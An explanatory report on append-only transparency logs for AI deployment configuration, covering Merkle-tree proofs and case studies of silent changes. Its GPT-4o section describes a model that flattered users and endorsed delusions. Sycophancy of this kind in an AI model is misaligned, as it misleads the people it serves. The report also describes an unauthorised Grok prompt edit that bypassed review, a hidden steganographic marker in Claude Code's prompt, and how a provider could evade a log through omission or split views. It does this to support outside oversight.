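# Append-only transparency logs for AI deployment configuration changes

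## Deployment configuration and how an append-only log works

A configuration transparency log is a proposed public record of the changes an AI provider makes to a system already in service. The provider would add an entry whenever it edited its chatbot's instructions, changed a safety setting or replaced the model with a different version under the same name. Cryptography would make the log append-only, so that anyone who had kept an earlier summary of it could detect if the provider later altered or removed an entry. Web browsers already rely on append-only logs for certificates, the digital documents used to verify a website's identity, and some software publishers log their releases the same way. No AI provider appears to keep a full log of its configuration changes. The closest systems in use are the logs for Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing, two services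 that handle users' AI requests on remote servers.

The proposal responds to a gap that *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found at nine companies that sell access to their own models through an API, the interface by which other programs call a model. Most of the nine publish substantial safety documentation, but none publishes anything that would let an outsider verify that the system now answering requests is the one the documentation describes. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose.

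### What a deployment configuration contains

A person opens the chat app of Lindholt, a fictional provider, and asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The app sends the question to a model called lindholt-chat. That name is an alias, a label whose target Lindholt can change. It currently points to lindholt-chat-0512, which is a snapshot, a name for one fixed version.

Lindholt's servers put a system prompt before the question, with standing instructions on tone, topics and caution that the user normally never sees. A refusal classifier, which is a small separate model, then scores the question from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a request for harmful help. If the score reaches a threshold, say 0.70, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise a router picks which of Lindholt's models will answer and how much computation it may use. That model may call tools such as a web search. A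 tokenizer splits all the text into the units that the model processes, and the model uses its weights, the numbers set during training, to compute probabilities for the next unit. Sampling defaults such as temperature govern how the server chooses among the possible units, and raising the temperature makes it favour the likeliest ones less, which gives more variety. A second classifier may check the answer before it is sent.

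The deployment configuration is everything on that path except the user's question: the weights version, the system prompt, the safety classifiers and their thresholds, the sampling defaults, the routing and the tools.

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes to a deployed system by the layer where they happen. The model layer covers changes to the weights through further training, distillation (training a model to imitate another) or quantization (storing the numbers at lower precision to save computation). The system layer covers the system prompt, classifiers, document retrieval, tools, routing, computation budgets and the tokenizer. Sampling defaults also belong here, though their list omits them. The surface layer is the product through which a request arrives. A chat app and an API may behave differently under the same model name, and a provider may swap the model mid-conversation.

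Abraham and Bucknall observe that current governance rules apply mainly to the model layer, while many changes happen in the system layer. Suppose the classifier gives the question about cleaning products a score of 0.78. The user gets a refusal if the threshold is 0.70 and an answer if it is 0.85. The weights are the same in both cases, and a safety report that names the snapshot still names the right one. Behavior can also differ between companies. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so GPT-5 behaves differently depending on where a customer buys it.

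Model names reveal little about which configuration is running. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases over nineteen months. Only two of the nine providers publish a central list of which snapshot each alias points to. Even when an API response includes a precise snapshot name, that name is the provider's own claim, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check that the weights, prompt and classifiers behind it match the system the provider evaluated.

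### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A log of configuration changes needs only a few cryptographic tools. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length; SHA-256, the function that most logs use, returns 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, even a tiny edit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so a hash can identify a file. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, already identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, so an evaluator who records the hash can return to the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other company they examined. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies.

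A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The signer uses a secret private key to sign a particular message, and anyone can use the matching public key, which is free to share, to check that the signature fits that message. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. A signer therefore cannot easily disown a signed log entry later, short of claiming that someone stole the private key.

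A commitment fixes a piece of information before its owner reveals it. Lindholt could publish the hash of its new system prompt today and the prompt itself next year, and readers could then hash the prompt and check that the two hashes match. If the content is easy to guess, such as a threshold, the owner has to add a random string before hashing. Otherwise, an outsider could hash every likely value until one matched.

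### Certificate Transparency and software releases

A configuration log would borrow a design that was developed in response to a break-in. A browser accepts a website as genuine because a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, has signed a certificate linking the site's name to its public key. Laurie, who helped create the design, points out in the 2014 article *Certificate Transparency* that there were several hundred such authorities and that any of them could vouch for any name on the web.

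In June 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and on July 10 issued the first of at least 531 rogue certificates. DigiNotar detected the breach on July 19, revoked the rogue certificates it knew of, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the intrusion, but it had missed some. According to *Black Tulip* (2012), the security firm Fox-IT's final report on the breach, attackers used one of these, a certificate for google.com, to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran, for weeks before someone posted its contents publicly on August 28. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. It had no complete record of the certificates issued in its name, and Google had no list it could check for certificates it hadn't ordered.

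That November, *Certificate Transparency* (2011), a post on Google engineer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, outlined a remedy that he and Ben Laurie had been working on. Authorities would register certificates in a public log, servers would present proof of registration, browsers would check the proof and domain owners would watch the log. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) turned this into a technical specification. An authority submits a new certificate to a log. The log's operator checks that the certificate traces back to a known authority, which keeps out spam, and immediately returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed maximum time. The time between promise and inclusion is called the merge delay. The website sends the timestamp to the browser with the certificate, and the browser rejects any certificate that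 comes without a valid timestamp.

The designers had first wanted to send a proof that the certificate was already in the log. But a reliable log runs on several servers in different places, and these have to agree on the order of entries before anyone can prove where a new one sits. Laurie writes that reaching agreement could take hours or even days during an outage, and the certificate authorities would not accept the delay. The promise to publish is faster but weaker. A later post on Langley's blog, ImperialViolet (2012), acknowledges that it moves the problem from authorities that fail to publish certificates to logs that break their promise to publish them. The designers therefore required promises from several independent logs and built the logs so that outsiders can check the operators' work.

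Binary transparency applies the idea to software releases; a binary is the compiled file that a user downloads and runs. The publisher logs a signed hash of each release, and the user, or the program that installs updates, checks that the downloaded file has an entry. Laurie notes that a logged release may still be malicious, but everyone can analyse it, which makes it much harder to secretly give one victim a special version. The log also protects publishers. According to Sigsum, an open-source project that runs this kind of log for signed checksums, an entry the publisher did not expect reveals that someone has compromised its signing system. Some releases are patches, and Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide for people who design logs, suggests that an entry for a patch could point back to the entry for the complete version it modifies. Most configuration changes are patches in this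 sense.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines transparency logs with trusted hardware to document a machine learning model's history from training data to deployment. Its design treats the service that keeps the records as trusted and focuses on dishonest hosting companies, model repositories and producers. This assumption does not work for a configuration log that the provider runs, because the provider is the party outsiders want to check.

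A second, more fundamental difference is that users of an AI system don't receive what the log records. With a certificate or a software release, the user's device has the logged item, so it can hash the item and look for a match in the log. Someone who asks Lindholt about cleaning products receives only an answer, while the prompt, the threshold and the weights stay on Lindholt's servers. AI systems can therefore use almost the same log structure, but their users can't perform the check that gives Certificate Transparency much of its effectiveness.

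### A Merkle tree over eight entries

Suppose that Lindholt does keep a log and has made eight configuration entries, each describing one change.

| Entry | Change | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Launches lindholt-chat on snapshot 0311, with its first prompt, classifier threshold (0.70) and defaults | all |
| 2 | Adds a web search tool | system |
| 3 | Lowers the default temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 | system |
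| 4 | Points the alias lindholt-chat to snapshot 0512 | model |
| 5 | Routes short questions to a smaller model | system |
| 6 | Edits the system prompt | system |
| 7 | Moves the refusal classifier's threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 | system |
| 8 | Raises the computation budget per answer | system |

A Merkle tree condenses the list into a single hash. Under the rules of Laurie and colleagues, the log software first hashes each of the eight entries to get the leaves, L1 to L8. It then joins neighbouring leaves and hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, remains.

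```
                     root
                /            \
           N1-4                N5-8
          /    \              /    \
      N1-2      N3-4      N5-6      N7-8
      /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
     L1  L2    L3  L4    L5  L6    L7  L8
```

A leaf is SHA-256(0x00 || entry) and an inner node is SHA-256(0x01 || left child || right child), where || joins two strings end to end. The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaves from inner nodes. Without them, a seven-entry log whose last entry was the 64 bytes L7 || L8 would have the same root as the real eight-entry log.

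The root depends on every entry. If Lindholt edits entry 6, L6 changes, and so do N5-6, N5-8 and the root. Lindholt signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is the log's checkpoint (called a signed tree head in Certificate Transparency). The checkpoint commits Lindholt to all eight entries, so anyone who keeps a copy can later use it to check whether any of them has changed, even if they never read the original entries.

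Suppose a journalist has the checkpoint for size 8 and wants to know whether the threshold change is in the log. Lindholt sends the journalist entry 7 and an inclusion proof containing the three hashes L8, N5-6 and N1-4. The journalist computes the remaining hashes herself.

```
L7   = SHA-256(0x00 || entry 7)
N7-8 = SHA-256(0x01 || L7   || L8)
N5-8 = SHA-256(0x01 || N5-6 || N7-8)
root = SHA-256(0x01 || N1-4 || N5-8)
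```

If the last line equals the root in the checkpoint, entry 7 is in the log. The proof takes 3 × 32 = 96 bytes. If Lindholt had shown her a doctored entry with a new threshold of 0.75, the first line would give a different L7, and Lindholt would have to find substitute hashes that lead to the same root, which amounts to breaking SHA-256. The proof needs no signature of its own, and she learns nothing from it about the text of the other entries beyond hashes.

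A consistency proof shows that a log's earlier entries have stayed the same as it grew. Suppose a researcher stored the checkpoint when the log had six entries and now sees the one for eight. The rule splits a list at the largest power of two smaller than its length, so the six-entry tree had four entries on the left and two on the right, and its root was the hash of N1-4 and N5-6. Lindholt sends N5-6, N7-8 and N1-4, again 96 bytes, and the researcher rebuilds both roots.

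```
root at size 6 = SHA-256(0x01 || N1-4 || N5-6)
N5-8           = SHA-256(0x01 || N5-6 || N7-8)
root at size 8 = SHA-256(0x01 || N1-4 || N5-8)
```

Both results must match the roots that Lindholt signed. Suppose Lindholt quietly rewrote the prompt text in entry 6 after the researcher stored her first checkpoint. If it sends the original N5-6, the first line matches the signed root but the third does not. If it sends the new N5-6, the first line fails to match. Both calculations use the same value, and after a rewrite no value gives the right result in both.

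*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, gives the general guarantee. Suppose there is a valid consistency proof between two checkpoints of sizes j and k, with j no larger than k. If an entry at position i in the first log and an entry at position i in the second both have valid inclusion proofs, the two entries must be identical. The paper's history tree is essentially the structure that Certificate Transparency adopted, except in how the two handle trees that are not full.

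Proofs grow slowly because each doubling of the log adds only one level to the tree. An inclusion proof has 3 hashes for a log of eight entries, 10 for a thousand, and 20, or 640 bytes, for a million. Laurie and colleagues show that a consistency proof never needs more than one hash beyond the height of the tree, so at most 21 for a million entries. At twenty configuration changes a day, Lindholt would take about 137 years to reach a million entries.

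### Hash chains, databases and Git

A hash chain, which is a simpler structure, would also expose tampering. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so an edit to entry 6 breaks the link to entry 7 and changes every later hash. But someone who holds only the latest hash has to follow every link from entry 7 to the end to verify that entry 7 is in the chain. Crosby and Wallach calculate that, for a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that one randomly chosen event is present, whereas their tree did it in 3 KB.

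A configuration log is much smaller than that, so the argument for a tree is weaker. At twenty changes a day, a year's hashes take up about 234 KB, which any researcher can quickly download. A tree is worthwhile if Lindholt wants to attach a proof to every answer it sends, including to phones, since a proof for a year of entries needs only 13 hashes (416 bytes).

An ordinary database offers much less, because an administrator can overwrite the row that recorded the threshold and the database will then return the new value as if it had always been there. Access controls and internal audit trails help against outsiders and careless staff, but the same organisation controls them. DigiNotar's certificate servers kept their logs on the machines that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found that someone had deleted or altered records. Investigators could treat a suspicious entry as a hint, but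 they could not conclude from the absence of one that nothing had happened.

Publishing the configuration in a Git repository seems closer to the goal, but the repository's owner can still rewrite its history. Git, the version-control system in which most programmers keep their code, identifies each saved version by a hash that covers its contents and the previous version's hash, so a repository already contains a hash chain. The owner can replace that chain with a new, equally well-formed one. Anyone who had downloaded the earlier history would notice the conflict at the next update, but a newcomer would have no sign of the change. Git allows signatures on individual versions, but the owner could sign both histories, and Git doesn't require anyone to state how long the one true history is or to prove that today's extends yesterday's. A transparency log requires both, using the signed checkpoint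 and the consistency proof. If Lindholt ever signs two checkpoints for size 8 with different roots, the pair is evidence of misconduct that anyone can verify.

### What append-only leaves open

These mechanisms detect tampering but don't prevent it. Lindholt could still delete its log or refuse to produce a proof, and Crosby and Wallach state that nobody can practically stop a dishonest logger from destroying records in its own custody. Detection also depends on auditing, so their security model assumes at least one honest auditor. It also requires those who submit entries to immediately pass on the checkpoints they receive, because a logger who knows that nobody will audit a checkpoint can change the entries it covers.

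An append-only log can contain false entries, even with diligent auditors. If Lindholt writes 0.85 in entry 7 and sets the classifier to 0.95, every proof above still verifies. The log shows that Lindholt made the statement and keeps Lindholt from changing it later. Certificate Transparency has the same limit by design. In Laurie's account, the people who read the log, not the log itself, judge whether a certificate is correct. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, a guide to building systems on such logs, urges designers to be clear about what an entry claims and to think about who can verify the claim. The owner of example.com can check a logged certificate because it knows which certificates it ordered, but nobody outside Lindholt knows what threshold its classifier uses.

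The log also can't reveal a change that was never entered. If Lindholt had raised the threshold without recording it, the log would go from entry 6 straight to the change in the computation budget, and its seven entries would still have a valid root and valid consistency proofs. Browsers deal with omission by rejecting certificates that don't carry a log's promise to include them, but no equivalent check exists yet for a chatbot's answers.

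The mathematics also guarantees consistency only between checkpoints that someone compares. Lindholt could keep two logs under one key, showing regulators the one in which the threshold is still 0.70 and customers the other. Each log would be append-only and internally consistent. This is called a split view, and it can be detected only when someone compares a checkpoint shown to one audience with a checkpoint shown to the other.

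## Silent and unauthorised changes to deployed AI systems

Between April 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had to explain five episodes in which a deployed system had changed, each after users had complained or investigated. In one, somebody edited a chatbot's instructions without permission. In the others, the company changed the system on purpose and said little or nothing about it, or its engineers introduced a fault without noticing. A log would have helped much more in some cases than in others, because a provider can record only the changes it knows about and is willing to admit to.

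The table lists the episodes by date. Grok is xAI's chatbot, Claude is Anthropic's family of models, and Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant, which runs on the developer's own computer. The last column gives the number of days from the first change to the company's fullest public account of it.

| System | What changed | Origin | First change | Days to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
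| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | weights | deliberate, barely announced | April 24, 2025 | 8 |
| Grok on X | system prompt | unauthorised edit | May 14, 2025 | 1 |
| Claude | routing and token selection | faults | August 5, 2025 | 43 |
| Claude Code | reasoning effort, stored reasoning, system prompt | two deliberate changes and a fault | March 4, 2026 | 50 |
| Claude Code | date line in the system prompt | deliberate, hidden | April 2, 2026 | about 90 |

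### The unauthorised edit to Grok

In the early hours of May 14, 2025, the version of Grok that replies to posts on X began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI's statement, reproduced in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, attributed this to someone changing the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning to make it give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said that the edit broke its policies and bypassed its code review for prompt changes. The company had reversed the edit by the time Bloomberg Law published *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), less than two days after the change. xAI did not say who was responsible.

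*xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI later blamed the same edit for an answer in which Grok doubted that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. This was the second unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, lists an earlier one that led to political censorship. It happened in February 2025, although the institute's table gives the year as 2024.

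Users caught the May edit quickly because the replies were bizarre. An edit that slightly biased Grok's political answers could have lasted much longer, and a log would be more useful for detecting that kind of change. Its usefulness depends on whether software or an employee writes the entry. If the deployment software writes it, and the servers refuse any prompt that has no entry, then the person who avoided the review would still have left a public record at 3:15 a.m. xAI's own staff could have set an alert for entries nobody had approved, which is the protection Sigsum describes for software publishers. If an employee writes the entry as one step of the review, anyone who skips the review also leaves no entry. Even an automatic entry would carry the company's signature, so it would show when the prompt changed but not who changed it.

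xAI chose a different remedy. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-hosting site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, and it announced new checks on employees' edits and a monitoring team working around the clock, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

### Deliberate changes with little or no notice

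On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and, by OpenAI's description, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

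Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its evaluations and a small user trial looked good, but none of those evaluations measured sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that after the release, users complained widely that ChatGPT was endorsing even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and the full account on May 2.

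In the full account, OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. The case is borderline because OpenAI had published some information, but in their scoring, Abraham and Bucknall count a change as silent unless the provider ties it to a specific named version and an effective date.

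A log would have gained three entries in five days, for the new weights, the emergency prompt edit and the return to the old weights. The first would have confirmed to puzzled users that ChatGPT had changed, and when. That would have been useful because OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name. But the entry couldn't have warned anyone about sycophancy, because OpenAI had not recognised the problem. The entry for the prompt edit might have been more informative. If it included the text, outsiders could have read on Sunday night what OpenAI thought it needed to correct, two days before its first statement.

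Two of the changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 were also deliberate. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that on March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The change wasn't silent, since Anthropic told users in a dialog in the program. Users still reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and most kept the default even after Anthropic added notices about the setting. Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

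On April 16, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final response. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations on each version, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the line on April 20. A log entry with the prompt's full text would have let outsiders run a similar experiment as soon as the line appeared, whereas an entry with only a hash would have shown only that the prompt had changed. Anthropic says the change did not affect the API, so testing the API would not have helped.

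The hidden marker in Claude Code is the hardest case for a log. Claude Code builds part of its system prompt on the user's machine, including a sentence that gives the current date. A developer writing as Thereallo (2026) showed in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* how the program could alter that sentence to carry information. If the user had set Claude Code to send requests to an address other than Anthropic's, the program compared that address with a concealed list of domains and a list of keywords naming Chinese AI companies. It then chose one of four nearly identical apostrophes to show whether the address matched neither list, only the domains, only the keywords or both. The ordinary apostrophe meant no match. If the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi, the program also wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens.

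Four apostrophe characters and two date formats give eight combinations, so each request could carry three bits of information that Anthropic could read on arrival. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking text is called steganography. Thereallo pointed out that the marker stayed inactive for most users, that anyone determined could avoid it by changing an address or a time zone, and that Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented field.

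The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, with exposing the feature first. The code had been in Claude Code since version 2.1.91, released on April 2, but Anthropic had left it out of the release notes. Schmalbach (2026), another developer, compared that version with the previous one and found only a plain date line in the older one. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, replied on X that the marker was an experiment launched in March to counter unauthorised resellers and distillation by competitors. He said his team had since adopted stronger protections and would remove the marker in the next day's release. Anthropic does not appear to have published a fuller account. Belanger (2026) reports in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* that Alibaba, one of the companies Anthropic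 has accused of copying its models' abilities, banned its employees from using Claude Code at work.

There is no evidence that the marker altered Claude's answers, so it may fall outside Abraham and Bucknall's definition of a silent update, which requires a material effect on what users see. A log of every prompt change would cover it. But Anthropic had a reason to keep this change secret, and a provider in that position would probably leave it out of the log or describe the line vaguely as "current date". If Anthropic had signed a record of its prompt that omitted the marker, anyone could have shown that the record was wrong by comparing it with the code on users' machines. Instead, the company had only left the marker out of its release notes, which it had never promised to make complete. Thereallo and Schmalbach also needed the program itself to find the marker, so they would have had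 nothing to inspect if Anthropic had altered the prompt on its own servers.

### Faults that nobody would have logged

In early August 2025, users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic did not explain why in detail until September 17, when *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed the problem to three overlapping faults.

The first bug, on August 5, sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its machines made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because the system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

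The second fault came from a misconfiguration on August 25 that occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. People who asked questions in English could see Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The third came from an attempted repair. Anthropic's software sometimes dropped the most likely next unit of text from consideration, and a workaround had covered one case of this since December 2024. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to fix what they took to be the root cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. With the workaround gone, a shortcut for finding the most probable units could return completely wrong results, only for certain models and batch sizes, and the same question might work on one attempt and fail on the next.

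Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. It posted brief notices on its status page before publishing a full account. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes one that described the first fault as affecting a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests between August 5 and September 4. By then some users suspected that the company was deliberately degrading its models to save money or capacity. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

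No log would have recorded these faults, because nobody at Anthropic knew about them. A log that covered routing in enough detail might have recorded the events that triggered them. Anthropic says complaints spiked on August 29 and its staff did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change made that day. A dated public log would have given outsiders the same clue, but the entry would have described a routine adjustment, and an entry for the repair would have described an improvement in precision.

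The third Claude Code change of spring 2026 was a fault of this sort. Anthropic meant to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour, which would make resuming faster and cheaper. The code it released on March 26 also cleared the reasoning on every turn after that, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several layers of tests. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10. A configuration log records what the operator intended to deploy, so even an honest entry for March 26 would have wrongly described the program as clearing old reasoning only once.

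A log could still have helped Anthropic answer the accusation that it had deliberately degraded its models. Users had only the company's word that it had not. If they had reason to believe that the log was complete, a month with no entries for smaller models or lower computation budgets would have supported the denial.

### What providers publish voluntarily

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute checked whether eight AI companies publish the system prompts of their most advanced systems. It found published prompts from Anthropic and xAI but none from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

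Anthropic has published its system prompts since August 2024 and committed to logging changes to them. This undercuts Neowin's suggestion that xAI was the first leading company to make its prompts public. Anthropic's *System prompts* page marks the differences between versions in bold. It covers the Claude website and mobile apps, and Anthropic says there that the updates do not apply to the API. The page's stated scope also leaves out Claude Code, where both prompt changes described above took place. The institute adds that, according to the developer Simon Willison, the published text omitted the descriptions of the tools available to the model.

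xAI's repository was broader when the institute looked. It held prompts for Grok 4 on the Grok website and X, for Grok 3, for the reply bot and for a feature that explains posts, as well as the text that xAI puts in front of requests to its API. It is a Git repository under xAI's control, however, so the company could rewrite its history, and nothing ties a published prompt to the one the servers load. An employee who gets around code review to edit the live prompt can leave the public copy as it was, unless the servers take their prompts directly from the repository.

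Neither company's published prompts would reveal new weights, a different threshold or a routing change. The GPT-4o update would not have appeared in a list of prompts until OpenAI tried to repair it. OpenAI later promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT and to explain their known limitations. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic said it would evaluate every change to that program's prompt on each model, and it built internal tools that make such changes easier to review and audit. Those tools could supply much of what a log entry needs, though Anthropic built them for its own staff.

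### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall measured this kind of disclosure more systematically with their Silent Updates Scorecard. It covers nine providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that serve models from several developers, including Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and Replicate. Twenty-nine questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement of old models, links to safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. The hosts had four questions of their own.

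One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, a date and a verbatim passage for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores, but did not rescore the providers. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that they have not measured how closely two independent raters would agree. Where every provider scored zero on a question, they searched for counterexamples before accepting the result, which makes the zeros more reliable than the totals. A low score means an outsider could find no disclosure, and they stress that it isn't evidence of misconduct.

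The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Eight of them keep a public changelog, but only two use it to flag changes relevant to safety. Seven publish quantitative safety results, but none lets an outsider link an API response to an evaluation, and none ties its content policy to a particular model version.

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for systems it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers can request a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report does not identify which snapshot OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest to providing this information, stating that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest among several internal versions, including versions without safeguards.

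Seven of the nine providers also run a chatbot, and none of those seven discloses which dated snapshot answers in it, so users who notice a change in a chat app cannot look up whether the model was replaced. API customers are better off if they can request a snapshot by name instead of an alias such as deepseek-chat, whose target has changed repeatedly. Among the hosts, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision of each model it runs. It serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights without stating the precision. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that providers could disclose such details.

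The Scorecard also covers contracts, because outsiders have to use a provider's service to check its claims. By Abraham and Bucknall's count, six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Only Cohere does so explicitly, forbidding use of its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have broader clauses about competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking. The count of six therefore depends on a legal reading that no court is known to have adopted. One case gives that reading some support. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

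Such terms could discourage researchers from running the repeated tests needed to detect changes statistically, and from publishing what they find. Cohere had the highest percentage score of the nine (62.9%) after Abraham and Bucknall excluded the chatbot questions that did not apply to it, so a company can document its models comparatively well and still forbid outsiders to test them. Abraham and Bucknall propose a set of triggers for disclosure and recommend a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period.

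## What a log entry records, and who may read it

This report has so far described each change in Lindholt's log in one line. To compare two entries, or to compare one with a safety report, an outsider also needs to know which product the entry covers, the exact configuration after the change, when the change took effect and who approved it. No AI provider keeps such a log, so there is no settled format. The table shows entries 6 and 7 in one possible format, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

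| Field | Entry 6 | Entry 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint and surface | lindholt-chat, chat app | lindholt-chat, chat app |
| Takes effect | June 9, 2026, 14:00 UTC | June 16, 2026, 09:30 UTC |
| Scope | all users | all users |
| Previous entry | 5e0b | a37f |
| Weights | snapshot 0512, 91c4 | snapshot 0512, 91c4 |
| System prompt | **d2e8** | d2e8 |
| Refusal classifier | 4fa1 | 4fa1 |
| Refusal threshold | 0.70 | **0.85** |
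| Sampling defaults | temperature 0.8 | temperature 0.8 |
| Routing | c610 | c610 |
| Tools | 1ad9 | 1ad9 |
| Approved by | product team | product and safety teams |
| Evaluations rerun | none | refusal tests, report 62f3 |

### The fields

The surface needs its own field because an app and an API can run different prompts under one model name. The scope field narrows the entry further, to a region or a group of users. The entry records when a change takes effect separately from when the log accepts the entry, since engineers may make an urgent fix before recording it.

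If Lindholt logs several products together, a reader can use the hash of the previous entry to trace one product's history without reading the other products' entries. The hash adds little security, because the tree already fixes the order of entries. Each entry also lists every component, including unchanged ones, so that a single entry describes the whole configuration. This adds less than a kilobyte.

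The tools field is hard to fill in because other companies run some of the tools and can change them without Lindholt doing anything. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes one remedy, in which software checks the signature on each tool's manifest (the file that describes the tool) before the tool runs, then adds accepted manifests to an append-only log. Lindholt could include the hashes of those manifests in its own entries.

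The approval field draws on *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which proposes that organisations keep a tamper-evident record of a model's whole life, from training data to incidents in use, including human decisions as well as technical events. An approval would name the person responsible and give the reason, the systems it covers, any limits (such as permitted countries) and the supporting documents. A separate type of record, the waiver, would cover temporary or limited departures from a standard control. The format could also require steps to happen in a set order, such as an approval before any high-risk deployment.

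If xAI's deployment software had written entries in this format, the entry for the 3:15 a.m. edit to Grok would have had an empty approval field. Lindholt's public entries name teams rather than people, partly because Ojewale and colleagues warn that such logs shouldn't be used to justify surveillance of workers.

The last field links a safety report to a full configuration, including the prompt and the threshold, whereas even the best current reports name only a snapshot. The "none" in entry 6 shows that when the new prompt took effect, Lindholt's latest safety results predated it.

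### One encoding, and a hash for each component

Identical settings must always produce identical bytes, or the hashes will show changes that never happened. Lindholt might store its sampling defaults in JSON, a common text format for structured data, as `{"temperature": 0.80, "max_length": 4000}`. Another program might save the same settings in the opposite order and write 0.8. The server would treat the two files alike, but their hashes would be unrelated. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define a canonical form that sorts the names, removes the spaces between elements and writes each number in one fixed way. Both files then become:

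```
{"max_length":4000,"temperature":0.8}
```

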